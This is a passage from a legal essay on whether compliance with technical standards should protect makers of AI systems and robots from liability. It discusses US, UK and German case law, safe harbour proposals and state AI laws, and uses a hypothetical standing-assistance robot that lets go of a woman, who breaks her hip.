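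Federal law does sometimes protect a company completely, by displacing (or "preempting") state tort law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, or a court can infer preemption, for instance because a state claim would conflict with a federal purpose. According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), defendants typically raise preemption in cases about prescription drugs and motor vehicles. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that a car should have had an airbag, because the federal regulator had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. But in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the court refused to infer preemption from federal regulation of drug labels alone.

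These rules look inconsistent because breaking a safety law can decide a case, while obeying one only occasionally does. Geistfeld, in *Tort Law in the Age of Statutes* (2014), finds a single principle behind them: courts defer when a statute or regulation rests on a policy decision that is relevant to the claim. The regulator in *Geier* had made such a decision about how much choice to give car makers, but Congress had made none about receivers on tugs.

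This is also a useful way to think about standards, although a committee lacks a legislature's authority. If a committee has studied a danger and set a limit for it, a court has good reason to give that limit weight. But the committee behind ISO 13482 did not decide how often a robot may let go of someone who is still unsteady, so a court has no committee decision to defer to on that point.

### What 107 cases show

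Hurwitz and Lu also studied how judges use standards in practice. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for opinions in which phrases such as "industry standard" appeared near "liability", or in which the names of standards bodies appeared alongside discussion of alternative designs. After reading the results, they kept 107 cases that discussed standards in some depth. In these cases, compliance was almost never conclusive, and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself.

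The judges kept returning to seven questions, which Hurwitz and Lu offer as a checklist for AI cases:

1. Is the claim about negligence or about a defect, and if a defect, which kind?
2. What is the standard supposed to prove?
3. Who wrote it?
4. Does it apply to this defendant and this risk?
5. Did it exist at the relevant time?
6. Is the dispute really about whether an expert's method is reliable?
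7. Does some law give compliance a special effect?

A standard can be evidence of more than whether the defendant was careless. A lawyer can use one to show that a safety device was technically possible, or that engineers already knew about a danger. Standards can also help to test a company's honesty. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), the judge let experts testify that a company had advertised compliance with certain standards without testing for it.

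Hurwitz and Lu acknowledge that their survey is not comprehensive, is too small for statistical analysis, and mixes jurisdictions with different rules. It also covers only reported cases, so it may miss claimants who settled for little or never sued because they faced a strong compliance argument. "Almost never" is a judgement from reading the cases rather than a calculated percentage.

Another limit is that Hurwitz used ChatGPT 5.2 Pro to help write the article. He gave it the case summaries and detailed outlines, asked it to look for further patterns, and revised its drafts of the parts on the survey and on AI. He also asked it whether it was making anything up, and told it to find a citation that was wrong. Some errors survived. One footnote quotes the words "collective and cumulative learning" from *The T.J. Hooper*, where they do not appear, and another combines the names of two separate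 cases. The main finding is still credible because it agrees with both Restatements, and Wittlin's *Evidence of Compliance* describes the traditional rule in much the same terms. But a lawyer should look up any individual case before relying on it.

### California and Pennsylvania disagree about what jurors may hear

Compliance with a standard can count as evidence only if the judge admits it. Judges usually do in negligence cases, because the jury has to assess the defendant's conduct. Admitting it is harder to justify in strict liability cases, because a product can be defective even if its maker took all possible care.

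*Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018) began when William Kim lost control of his Toyota Tundra pickup and went off an embankment. He claimed that the truck was defective because it lacked vehicle stability control, which helps to prevent skids, as a standard feature (Kruger, 2018). The jury heard that no manufacturer at the time fitted it as standard on pickups, and found for Toyota. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It ruled that a manufacturer cannot escape liability by using industry custom to show that it acted reasonably. However, custom can help a jury decide whether a product is as safe as it should be, given the feasibility and cost of alternatives, as the law firm Horvitz & Levy reports in *Supreme Court allows limited defense use of custom-and-practice evidence in products liability* (2018). The firm had filed a brief in the case.

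Toyota could therefore argue that if no manufacturer fitted the system as standard, fitting it might have been difficult or expensive, but it could not argue that it had been careful because everyone else left the system out. Jurors may struggle to keep these arguments apart, and defence lawyers have little reason to clarify the difference.

Pennsylvania avoids the problem by keeping out evidence of compliance. Michael Sullivan was standing on a six-foot mobile scaffold when its platform collapsed under him. He argued that a user could accidentally knock loose the two rotating pins that held the platform in place. The trial judge did not let the manufacturer's expert testify that the scaffold complied with federal workplace safety rules and an ANSI standard.

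In *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023), the jury was not shown evidence that the scaffold complied with safety standards. The jurors asked whether the federal safety agency inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider the agency at all. When they asked to examine a scaffold, the defence lawyer had to cover its certification labels with exhibit stickers. They awarded Sullivan $2.5 million, and the Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the judgment, reasoning that compliance evidence concerns the manufacturer's conduct and a standards body's opinion rather than the product itself.

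This has some logic. A bad pin is no safer because every manufacturer uses it, which is essentially Hand's point. But the trial judge had also told the jurors to consider "what product a reasonable manufacturer would design". It is hard to see why they should answer that without hearing which designs manufacturers and regulators had found acceptable. California's rule seems better, even though it makes the jurors' task harder. Wittlin places Pennsylvania in a clear minority, though it is not the only state there.

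The Pennsylvania rule also affects how lawyers plan a case. Sullivan originally claimed negligence as well but withdrew that claim at trial, leaving only the strict liability claim, for which evidence of compliance with standards was inadmissible.

### England and Germany

English judges also treat standards as evidence, but an official code can carry a lot of weight. In *Baker v Quantum Clothing* (2011), workers from knitting factories had lost some of their hearing after years of noise between 85 and 90 decibels. A 1972 government code had set the limit at 90 decibels. By three votes to two, the UK Supreme Court held that an ordinary employer could reasonably rely on the code until the late 1980s, when it became clear that stricter rules were coming.

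The protection was weaker for employers who knew more. The trial judge had found that some larger companies understood the danger at lower noise levels several years before the rest of the industry, and so should have acted earlier. Lord Dyson, in the majority, also said that following a code might not be enough if, for example, lobbying had weakened it or it had fallen behind scientific knowledge.

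This compromise addresses much of Hand's worry. The noise code came from government, not from the knitting industry, and employers could rely on it only while they had no good reason to doubt it. A robot maker could be in the same position as the better-informed companies. It owns the training data and the fault reports, so it may know about sliding slippers years before any committee does.

*Wilkes v DePuy* (2016) concerned strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. A metal part of an artificial hip had broken about three years after surgeons implanted it. The judge rejected the patient's claim. He said that compliance with mandatory standards can carry considerable weight when a regulator has set them at a level it thinks safe, but is not an automatic defence. Voluntary standards would presumably carry less weight, particularly if no regulator had endorsed them.

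German courts generally regard technical standards as a minimum. In 2009 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a BMW driver who had swerved onto the rough edge of a road. His side airbags went off, and he blamed them for a stroke he then suffered. The court held that a manufacturer must adopt the safety measures that the state of science and technology makes possible when it puts a product on the market, provided that they are reasonable. Much like Hand, it reasoned that following industry practice is not enough, because that practice can lag behind what is technically possible. It sent the case back to the lower court to examine the facts further.

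### Using standards to attack software

Claimants can use standards too. In 2007, Jean Bookout was leaving an Oklahoma highway in a 2005 Toyota Camry when, she said, the car sped up and would not stop. The crash injured her and killed her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota argued that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA engineers had examined Toyota's electronic throttles for the US government and found no electronic cause of such accidents.

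At the 2013 trial, the claimants' software expert, Michael Barr, testified that his team had read Toyota's source code and found about 80,000 violations of MISRA C, a voluntary set of rules for writing safer C programs. He also explained how the failure of one software task could leave the throttle open. Another expert, Philip Koopman, criticised Toyota's safety engineering by comparing it with accepted practice for critical software. The jury awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before jurors could consider punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant.

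The verdict does not establish that breaking MISRA C is negligent. Jurors give no reasons, and many departures from coding rules are harmless. The experts also could not show from a recording that the suspected fault had occurred in Bookout's car. But the rules helped them explain to ordinary people why the code was risky, and made the criticism look like more than personal taste.

Learned behaviour makes this kind of attack harder. An expert could check the program around the robot's assistance policy for MISRA C violations, but the policy's millions of weights contain no C statements to check. The woman's lawyer would need to criticise something else, such as the choice of training data or the lack of tests with slippery footwear. If no detailed standard covers those choices, her expert has to explain what careful developers do without a rule to point to.

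### The robot's test report in court

The woman with the broken hip might sue in an American state for both negligence and defective design. The maker would offer the report that the force limiter meets its product standard and the certificate for the maker's own management system.

Her lawyer might first try to have the test report and the management certificate excluded. In Pennsylvania, the judge would probably exclude both from the design claim but could let the jury hear them on negligence. Elsewhere, the test report has a good chance of being admitted. In *Bhoodai v. Employers Assurance* (2022), another of Hurwitz and Lu's cases, the court thought the ISO standards involved were trustworthy, partly because of how ISO develops them. The court treated the standards as one factor for the jury and would not let a violation count as automatic breach. The management certificate is less useful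 on the design claim because it describes how the company organises itself.

A harder problem for the maker is that the test report may not fit the accident. Courts often exclude a standard that applies to somebody else. In *Whyte v. Stanley Works*, a manufacturer wanted to use a hammer standard to show that a customer had misused its hammer, but the court thought jurors might wrongly conclude that the standard bound the customer. Several courts have refused to apply workplace rules for employers to machine manufacturers. The robot's standard applies to its maker, but the force limiter's test did not cover the risk of the arm giving way. The judge might exclude the report for that reason or, more likely, let her lawyer point out the mismatch to the jury.

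A standard's date also affects what it can prove. Suppose the maker sold the robot in 2025, and a later edition of ISO 13482 recommended foot sensors. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a standard published in 1975 did not by itself prove what the industry had known in 1974. But in *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeal court let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been feasible. The woman could use the new edition as evidence that foot sensors would work, but she would need other evidence that the maker should have thought of them in 2025.

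Software updates complicate this. If the maker retrained the policy after her fall, American evidence rules would generally stop her from using the change to prove fault, although she might use it to show feasibility if the maker disputed that. If the maker had sent out new weights a month before the fall, the court would have to decide whether to look at the standards in force when she bought the robot or when it installed the update. Hurwitz and Lu list this as an open question. The date of the update seems more sensible for a product that changes its behaviour this way, at least for any fault that the update introduced.

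Next, the judge would look at the experts' methods. American judges can exclude an expert whose reasoning is unreliable, even if the expert cites a standard. In *Milanowicz v. Raymond* (2001), the court excluded the opinion of an expert who listed relevant standards in his report but never applied them. In *Norris v. Excel Industries* (2015), the judge was not convinced that ANSI had adopted the safety hierarchy that an expert relied on. The woman's expert would have a stronger basis in ISO 13482, which does tell designers to remove a hazard before relying on warnings. But the expert would still have to explain why the maker should have identified the danger of letting go too early, describe a workable alternative, and show that it would probably have prevented this fall. Trials with the one-second rule and a sliding slipper would help a lot.

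If no standard covers learned assistance policies, an expert might borrow from one for a different kind of machine. In *Jaycox v. Terex* (2021), the court allowed an expert to use "equivalent" standards and let the jury decide how much weight to give them. Experts in AI cases will probably need to borrow standards often.

The jury then has to weigh the evidence. The certificate shows that the company at least had procedures for finding problems, so her lawyer would ask what those procedures found. If the maker's own rules required trials with unsteady users and the team skipped them, the internal documents could hurt the maker more than any ISO standard. If the team tested hundreds of realistic slips and found no problem, that would help the maker much more than the certificate.

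### The price of leaving it to courts

Companies understandably dislike this approach. A robot maker can follow every applicable standard and still not know whether a jury will think it did enough. Two juries could reach opposite verdicts about the same robot. Jurors will also judge the design knowing that someone fell, which makes the fall seem easier to foresee than it was. A manufacturer worried about liability might stop selling to frail people, some of whom would then fall while getting up without help.

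Compliance often helps, so the uncertainty is smaller than it sounds. Primerus, a network of law firms, notes that the defendant in *Norris* won without a trial by showing that it had complied with an ANSI standard. Hurwitz and Lu find that compliance tends to carry substantial weight when the claimant cannot offer a concrete alternative design or other evidence of danger. Compliance also usually protects a company from punitive damages. In *Hernandez v. Crown Equipment* (2015), the judge dismissed a punitive damages claim because the forklift met the relevant standards. A careful maker may still have to pay compensation, but it can usually insure against that.

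If compliance ended the case, the maker would gain certainty, but the woman would bear any loss from risks the committee had overlooked. That might be tolerable under a mature standard that reflects decades of accidents, but it is much harder to justify for learned behaviour, where committees have little experience to draw on. A legislature can still decide that the benefits are worth it, and voters can at least remove the legislators who made that choice. Some American states have created statutory presumptions in favour of companies that comply with certain standards.

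But courts give rather thin guidance. Hand could tell tug owners to buy a radio. A jury that finds a robot maker negligent, however, does not have to say how many simulated slips would have been enough. The next maker may learn only that the last one ran too few. Companies also settle many claims before trial, including some of the early chatbot lawsuits, so even this guidance accumulates slowly.

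## The view that compliance should protect the defendant

A compliance defence would give a company some protection if it followed a named standard and its product still hurt someone. This would reduce the uncertainty that companies face in court. Lawyers use the term "safe harbour" for a statute that offers protection on stated conditions.

Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argues that compliance with standards should help protect the defendant, using self-driving cars as his example. His proposal offers less protection than many safe harbours, because a company that followed every standard could still lose the case.

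### Car makers and their missing promises

American cars must meet federal safety standards, but when Marchant published his article in July 2025, the regulator had written none for automated driving. It had said in 2020 that doing so might be premature. Marchant thinks such standards would suit automated driving poorly anyway. Federal law requires them to rest on objective, repeatable tests. Engineers could easily design a car to pass a test announced in advance, but the real danger lies in situations unlike anything in the car's training data.

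Private bodies have moved faster. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any component failing, which is also how the standing-assistance robot came to let go. An IEEE standard lists the minimum assumptions designers should make about how other road users behave. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough. SAE, the automotive engineers' association, was working on ways to measure driving performance, but planned to let regulators and the market decide what performance is acceptable.

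Engineers from the car companies helped write these documents, and the companies have praised them. Yet no maker of autonomous vehicles had publicly committed to following any of them. Marchant attributes this to the lack of the usual incentive. A company that ignores the standard for film speeds sells film that works badly in everyone's cameras, so it has a commercial reason to conform. Following a safety standard takes engineering time and creates legal responsibility, and it may not increase the company's sales. Some legal protection would give the company a reason to commit.

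Marchant also thinks these standards deserve the weight. The people who write them have design and manufacturing experience that regulators and jurors mostly lack, and they can revise a document faster than an agency can revise a regulation. The publisher of UL 4600 brought out a second version less than two years after the first. Congress has already told federal agencies to use private consensus standards, where practical, instead of writing their own. Marchant himself chairs an IEEE group that is writing a standard on how organisations should govern AI.

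### A shield with a sword attached

Marchant calls his proposal a partial shield. Compliance would count in the maker's favour in both negligence and design defect claims, but the claimant could still argue that the standard was outdated or too weak. Most American courts already allow evidence of compliance. Marchant wants them to give it real weight, and wants state legislatures to confirm its importance by statute.

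A claimant could also use non-compliance with a standard as evidence of fault. In *Donlon v. Gluck Group* (2011), a federal judge in New Jersey held that a staircase's failure to meet a voluntary standard was enough evidence of a defect for the case to go to a jury, although the jurors could still find the standard unpersuasive. Claimants can use such evidence even against companies that never promised to follow the standard, so a car maker would gain little by making no such promise.

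Under this plan, the first car maker to adopt a standard cannot be sure of much protection, because courts give less weight to a standard that the industry has not widely accepted. Car makers therefore have less reason to go first. Marchant raises this problem and suggests that courts might want to reward early adopters anyway. He leaves open how much protection a company should get for following three out of five relevant standards. He also notes that nobody offered third-party certification for any of the autonomous vehicle standards, so a jury might struggle to tell whether a company had complied.

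This protection would matter most for punitive damages. Car makers fear these because jurors tend to distrust exotic technology and to be harsh when a product sold as a safety improvement injures someone. Compliance already usually protects a company from punitive damages, because a jury generally has to find something like reckless disregard for safety to award them.

Courts make exceptions for companies that knew about a danger. In *General Motors v. Moseley* (1994), a Georgia court allowed punitive damages where there was evidence that the manufacturer had resisted a safer design for economic reasons. By the same logic, the robot maker should keep its protection if nobody there had thought of sliding slippers, but lose it if managers had read 40 reports of them and done nothing. Protection from punitive damages is the easiest part of Marchant's proposal to accept, because the woman would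 still receive compensation for her hip.

### A common yardstick for courts and insurers

Juries may also judge a company's choices years after it made them. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, describes a juror deciding whether a company chose reasonable tests ten years earlier, when the field was new and messy. By then, other companies would learn little from the verdict about what to do next. A standard in force when the company released its product would at least give the jury a benchmark from that time.

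European courts have a similar gap to fill. Frattone found that the European Commission's 2022 proposals on AI liability made some facts easier to prove but did not specify how much care anyone should take. She expects standards to help, in different ways for different people. A court could hold an AI professional to AI standards, and a doctor using a diagnostic system to whatever practices emerge in medicine. A consumer should mainly follow the instructions, and might be excused for carelessness if the seller had encouraged too much trust in the system.

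Frattone would let judges depart from a standard when the circumstances justify it. She also argues that defendants should not be at fault merely for departing from the standard if they can show that another technique was adequate. That would rightly blunt Marchant's sword. If the robot maker had found a better way to detect an unsteady person than any committee had described, the law should not pressure it to use the older method.

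Insurers have a separate reason to want a common standard. Suppose one insurer covers 500 robot makers. Accidents at one company have little to do with accidents at another, so the total stays fairly predictable. But if a court rules that every standing-assistance robot needs foot sensors, the expected cost of all 500 policies rises at once. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that a widely adopted standard reduces this risk by making courts' expectations more stable. It also saves each insurer from writing its own questionnaire, and audit records can help defend the insured company later.

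Their precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which property insurers founded in 1894 because electrical equipment was creating a new fire hazard. UL wrote standards, tested products against them and certified those that passed. At first no law required its mark, but insurers and retailers came to expect it, and building codes later made some certified products compulsory. This sequence gave engineers and insurers time to find out which requirements worked before they became law.

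Trout and colleagues expect American courts to keep weighing the costs and benefits of further precautions, as Hand did. They think certification will almost never decide a case by itself, and they do not claim that it should. They also predict that courts will look to the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than to ISO/IEC 42001. In cybersecurity cases, American courts already prefer a NIST framework to the ISO equivalent, apparently because it is free and comes from a government body. Trout and two of the colleagues work for a company that maintains a rival AI standard, as they disclose.

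### From evidence to immunity

Legislatures can choose how strongly compliance protects a defendant. The weakest form of protection, found in Washington State's product liability act, lets jurors consider whether a product met governmental or non-governmental standards. The federal law on car safety standards also leaves room for a jury to find liability, since it provides that compliance "does not exempt a person from liability at common law".

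A rebuttable presumption is stronger because the court must assume a fact until the other side disproves it. Utah courts presume that a product is free of defects if its design or testing conformed to the government standards for the industry at the time. The state's Supreme Court held in *Egbert v. Nissan* (2007) that a claimant can rebut this presumption by showing that a defect is more likely than not. Claimants would have to show that even without the presumption, so it may mainly affect what the judge tells the jury.

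Texas gives its presumption more force. If a product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question, the claimant must show that the standard was inadequate to protect the public, or that the manufacturer withheld or misrepresented relevant information to the government. Under Colorado's product liability statute, complying with a government standard creates a presumption that the product was not defective, and violating one creates the opposite presumption if the violation contributed to the injury.

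The presumptions in all three states depend on government standards. Compliance with ISO 13482 would not trigger them unless a government had adopted it, so they would do little to protect the robot maker.

An affirmative defence defeats a claim even if the claimant proves everything normally required, but the defendant must prove that it meets the defence's conditions. Ohio created one for data breaches in 2018. A business can use it against tort claims that blame a breach on poor security if its cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework such as NIST's. Ohio's law is probably the closest existing model for what many AI companies would like, since it relies on voluntary frameworks and applies when private individuals sue.

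Immunity goes furthest because it removes liability altogether, usually with a few exceptions. A 1995 Michigan law came close to giving drug makers immunity. If the federal Food and Drug Administration had approved a drug and the company had complied with the approval, an injured patient generally could not win a product liability claim unless the company had misled or bribed the agency. Michigan repealed the rule in 2023. Even this protection depended on a regulator examining each drug, which is much more scrutiny than a robot gets when its maker declares compliance with a standard.

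### What American AI laws actually protect

Several states now mention outside standards in their AI laws, which Fryc surveys in *Incentives or Obligations?* for the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. Most of these laws require companies to do something or protect them from legal action by the state, and would not affect the woman's claim about her hip.

| Law or bill | Role of outside standards | Who can use them as a defence | Protection in private injury suits |
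|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2025 | One route to escaping a state penalty | Anyone the attorney general sues under the act | None |
| Colorado, 2024 | Required for some risk programmes, and part of a defence | Developers, deployers and others facing the attorney general | None |
| Colorado, 2026 replacement | None named | Nobody | None |
| California, frontier AI act | Developers must disclose whether and how they use them | Nobody | None |
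| New York, RAISE Act | Developers must disclose how they handle them | Nobody | None |
| Montana, 2025 | Deployers must consider them when AI runs critical infrastructure | Nobody | None |
| Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills, 2026 | Proposed conditions for a safe harbour | Developers and deployers | Yes, against product liability claims |

The defence in the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* (2025) is narrower than Fryc suggests in describing it as an affirmative defence for companies that comply with NIST's framework. The code's chapter on AI bans certain uses, such as intentionally encouraging suicide or unlawful discrimination. A company that violates the chapter can escape liability if it discovers the violation through outside feedback, testing, following state agency guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review route requires the company to comply substantially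 with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework.

A company could therefore follow NIST's guidance closely, learn about its violation from the attorney general, and have no defence under this clause. It would still have 60 days to fix the problem before the state could sue. The Texas Legislature also created a presumption that the defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter", even if the defendant followed no standard. This presumption is a little odd because most of the bans depend on the company's intent rather than its care. Only the attorney general can bring the main enforcement action, and the chapter gives no defence against an ordinary negligence suit.

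Colorado's first AI law dealt with discrimination in decisions about matters such as jobs and loans. It required companies to use reasonable care and required deployers, the businesses using the systems, to run risk programmes based on NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or something comparable. According to IRMI, a publisher of insurance guidance, a company had a defence if it discovered and cured its violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise complied with a recognised framework. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required the company to prove this defence, and limited both the defence and the act's presumptions to actions by the attorney general.

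The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. It will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). It drops both the duty of reasonable care and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) instead requires notices, records and an opportunity for human review. It expressly provides that complying with it is no defence under other laws, and it does not change existing product liability rights.

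The disclosure laws in California and New York could even help claimants. If a developer publishes a statement that it follows a standard and then ignores the standard, the claimant's lawyer can show the statement to a jury.

The 2026 bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont are the ones that would affect people injured by an AI system, because they proposed a safe harbour from product liability suits. According to Fryc, to qualify, a developer would have to test and audit its system "consistent with industry best practices" and send the state attorney general a data sheet covering the system's intended uses, training data, foreseeable risks and adversarial test results. A deployer would need only a risk management framework that incorporated outside standards.

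The phrase "industry best practices" raises the same problem as *The T.J. Hooper*. If no robot maker runs trials with slippery footwear, a company could omit them and still claim to follow best practice. The data sheet is a better idea because it would create a dated record of the risks the company had identified.

The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from civil suits over errors their AI makes while professionals such as doctors are using it to serve clients. Developers would have to publish technical documentation about their models, and would lose protection if they were reckless. The bill requires disclosure rather than compliance with a technical standard, and it would not cover a robot that an older person uses alone at home.

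Fryc thinks that courts already use frameworks like NIST's to define reasonable care in AI cases, and that following these frameworks can decide most strict liability cases. Neither claim has much support yet. The decisions Fryc cites for the first concern older kinds of accident, such as one on a cruise ship's walkway, and the second goes well beyond what Hurwitz and Lu found in their 107 cases.

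### Committees with an interest in the outcome

Any protection for compliance gives more power to the people who write the standard. Marchant accepts that technical committees consist mainly of industry experts and that this could bias the standards. He first replies that these engineers usually want to make products safer, not to help their employers win future lawsuits. He also criticises a Wisconsin decision, *Fayerweather v. Menard*, which approved the exclusion of a ladder standard as evidence of industry custom because people from outside the industry had helped to write it. Such a rule would penalise the more balanced committees.

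His last reply is more persuasive. If a standard looks too favourable to industry, the claimant's lawyer can say so and the jury can discount it. But this works only if compliance gives the defendant partial protection. Under an immunity, or a defence with no exception for weak standards, neither judge nor jury could act on the argument. The Texas product liability statute offers one way to avoid this problem, because it lets a claimant challenge the standard itself.

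The self-driving car standards are some evidence against the crudest version of this objection, that the committees simply wrote down whatever suited the manufacturers. Manufacturers have been reluctant to promise compliance, which suggests that the standards are demanding, though their reluctance may also reflect ordinary legal caution.

Defendants can exploit industry custom more easily than a written standard. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, if OpenAI were held to a professional standard of care, as doctors are, it could credibly say that it does more to prevent harm than most similar companies, and more than custom requires, because the industry has few norms about responsible release. A safe harbour based on "best practices" has much the same weakness.

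Perhaps insurers should write the standards instead. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have balanced incentives, because they want to sell policies to developers but must also pay when those developers hurt people. They concede in a footnote that this depends on how well the liability system works. An insurer pays for a broken hip only if the robot maker is liable for it, so a very strong liability shield would reduce both the insurer's payouts and its interest in whether the standard prevents falls. Insurers can therefore be better trusted with a standard when compliance gives only limited protection.

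Some proposals would have governments license independent organisations to verify products. Each organisation would write its own standard and offer voluntary audits against it, and the maker of a product that passed would be presumed to have met its duty of care. Developers might look for the most lenient verifier, so the scheme's success would depend largely on whether the government revoked the licences of bad verifiers.

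### Standards that go out of date

Speed is one of Marchant's main arguments for private standards, but they are fast only compared with federal regulation. Even two years, which is quick for a standard, is quite slow for AI. Trout and colleagues expect ISO/IEC 42001 to be revised about every five years. They admit that the standard Trout's own company maintains, which changes every quarter, is something of a moving target.

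A committee can avoid frequent revision by asking for "state-of-the-art" testing without defining the term. The standard then stays current, but it gives developers and auditors little help, and a company would not know in advance whether it qualified for protection. More specific requirements would make this clearer, but they would become outdated sooner.

Statutes can reduce the problem by referring to the most recent version of a standard, as Texas does with NIST's profile. Ohio's data breach law gives businesses a year to adapt when a framework changes, which seems fair because rebuilding a security programme takes time. But automatic updating means that legislators approve protection based on text that hasn't been written yet.

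For learned systems, the law would also have to specify which version of the product the protection covers. Suppose an auditor approved the standing-assistance robot in March, the maker sent out retrained weights in May, and the woman fell in June. The maker complied with the standard in March, but the auditor did not examine the policy that let her go. A sensible safe harbour would require the maker to show that it had repeated the relevant checks after the update.

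Trout and colleagues themselves warn that legislators could lock in a standard too early. The standard might have little connection with actual risk or be easy to game. Electrical codes mostly avoided this problem because UL's standards had been used for years before they became compulsory, while an AI standard published last year has no comparable record.

### When the minimum becomes the maximum

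The most serious worry is that a shield would discourage precautions that the standard does not mention. Take the foot plate from the earlier example, which costs $50 per robot and prevents $200 of expected injuries. Suppose the standard doesn't require it. If injured users recover their losses with probability *q*, the maker saves *q* × $200 in compensation by fitting the plate, so it is worth fitting when

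$$q \times 200 > 50,$$

or when *q* is more than 25%.

If claimants win 60% of the time, the plate saves the maker $120 and pays for itself. A mild presumption might reduce their chances to 40%, and the plate would still save $80. But a strong defence that cuts their chances to 10% leaves a saving of only $20, which is less than the plate costs. The maker would then omit it, even though each plate would produce a net benefit of $150. These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out reputation and the many injured people who never sue, but the example shows why the strength of the protection matters so much.

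Defenders of a shield can reply that it also encourages companies below the standard to improve. If most robot makers currently skip basic checks, persuading them to comply could prevent more injuries than the missing foot plates would have. The overall effect depends on how many companies start below the standard and how many would otherwise have gone beyond it. Nobody has good figures on that for learned systems. Until someone does, a partial shield is the safer choice, because it rewards companies below the standard for improving and still gives the others a reason to take further precautions.

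Legislators could also limit the protection to risks that the standard addresses, much as judges can already keep a standard from the jury if it does not fit the accident. The robot maker's test report would then protect the maker if the arm had pushed too hard. It would not help if the arm had let go too early, unless a committee had by then written a requirement for that.

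## The view that the system's behaviour should be judged, whatever standard was followed

Whether a standard counts as evidence or as a defence, the woman's lawyer has to read the hazard analysis, find out what the maker tested, and pay an expert to explain both. Some writers think the woman should be able to skip most of this. They would compare how well the robot held her with how well a suitable person or machine would have done.

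A case can end early if the plaintiff has no expert. Insurance Journal's *Driver Fails to Back Up Claim That Tesla Touchscreen Defect Caused Accident* (2026) describes a woman who said that a faulty touchscreen in her 2021 Tesla had made her lose control. In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled for Tesla without a trial because claims about complex vehicle software need expert testimony and she offered only her own. Jean Bookout's lawyers had a team reading Toyota's source code, which few people with a modest injury could afford.

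If a human carer had let go while the woman's slipper was sliding, a court would consider whether a competent carer would have kept hold of her, and nobody would investigate the carer's training.

### The computer as a driver

William Widen is a law professor, and Philip Koopman is the engineer who criticised Toyota's safety engineering in the Bookout case. In *Winning the Imitation Game* (2023), they propose that legislatures create a legal category called the "computer driver". If a computer driver drove negligently and hurt someone, the injured person could sue the manufacturer for negligence.

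The court would establish what the car did, then ask whether an attentive, unimpaired human driver in the same situation would have avoided the crash or made it less severe. If so, the manufacturer would be liable. If not, it would owe nothing for the driving, though a claim over a defective part could still succeed. The manufacturer could reduce its share of the liability by showing that the victim or another driver was careless.

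Koopman (2023), in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts*, stresses that an automated vehicle should be compared with a reasonable driver, not an average one. He would apply ordinary negligence to everyday crashes and keep product liability for its more usual role.

Judging the system's behaviour creates an unusual kind of negligence, because the manufacturer may have done nothing careless. Its engineers could run every known test and the company would still be liable if its self-driving car ran a red light. But the law already treats people this strictly. Mr Menlove was liable for the fire that started in his hayrick, even if he sincerely believed it was safe, and English law holds even learner drivers to the standard of a competent driver.

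Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, also reject the defence that a system is safer overall. They imagine a car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its owner sleeps, as the manufacturer had invited him to do. A human driver would probably be negligent for breaking the traffic law, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to excuse a computer because its fleet has halved the death rate.

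Some of the cases need finer judgement. In one, based on a real crash, a robotaxi turns left at night across the path of a speeding vehicle. It has calculated that the other vehicle will slow down and turn off, as the lane markings require. The other vehicle carries straight on, and the robotaxi stops directly in front of it. The speeding driver is at fault, but a careful driver in the robotaxi's position would have waited a few seconds for the road to clear.

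The standing-assistance robot would naturally be compared with a competent carer, who would probably have felt the woman's weight shift and held on. She could win her case without seeing the training data, but she would still need a record of the forces on the arm that evening, and the maker probably has the only copy.

### A weighted average of people and machines

Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, argues that an AI system's overall safety should decide whether it is negligent. He thinks comparing AI with people alone sets too low a bar, because AI can and should outperform people at many tasks. Comparing AI only with other AI is often impossible because there are too few systems. He would therefore compare a system with all the people and AI systems that do the same task, and call it negligent if it causes injuries more often than that group as a whole.

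Suppose people cause 4 injuries per million miles, and two automated systems, A and B, cause 1 and 3. If *w* stands for each group's share of the miles driven, the baseline is

$$\text{baseline} = 4w_{\text{people}} + 1w_A + 3w_B.$$

| Share of miles: people, A, B | Baseline | System A (rate 1) | System B (rate 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 3.8 | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 3.0 | Reasonable | Just reasonable |
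| 20%, 40%, 40% | 2.4 | Reasonable | Negligent |

B drives equally well in every row, but it counts as negligent once the two systems together do more than half the driving, because A lowers the baseline below 3. If B were the only automated system, the baseline would never fall below 3, however many miles B drove. So automation alone does not make the test stricter for B. B would fail only if the others in the pool improved or a better system took a large enough share of the driving.

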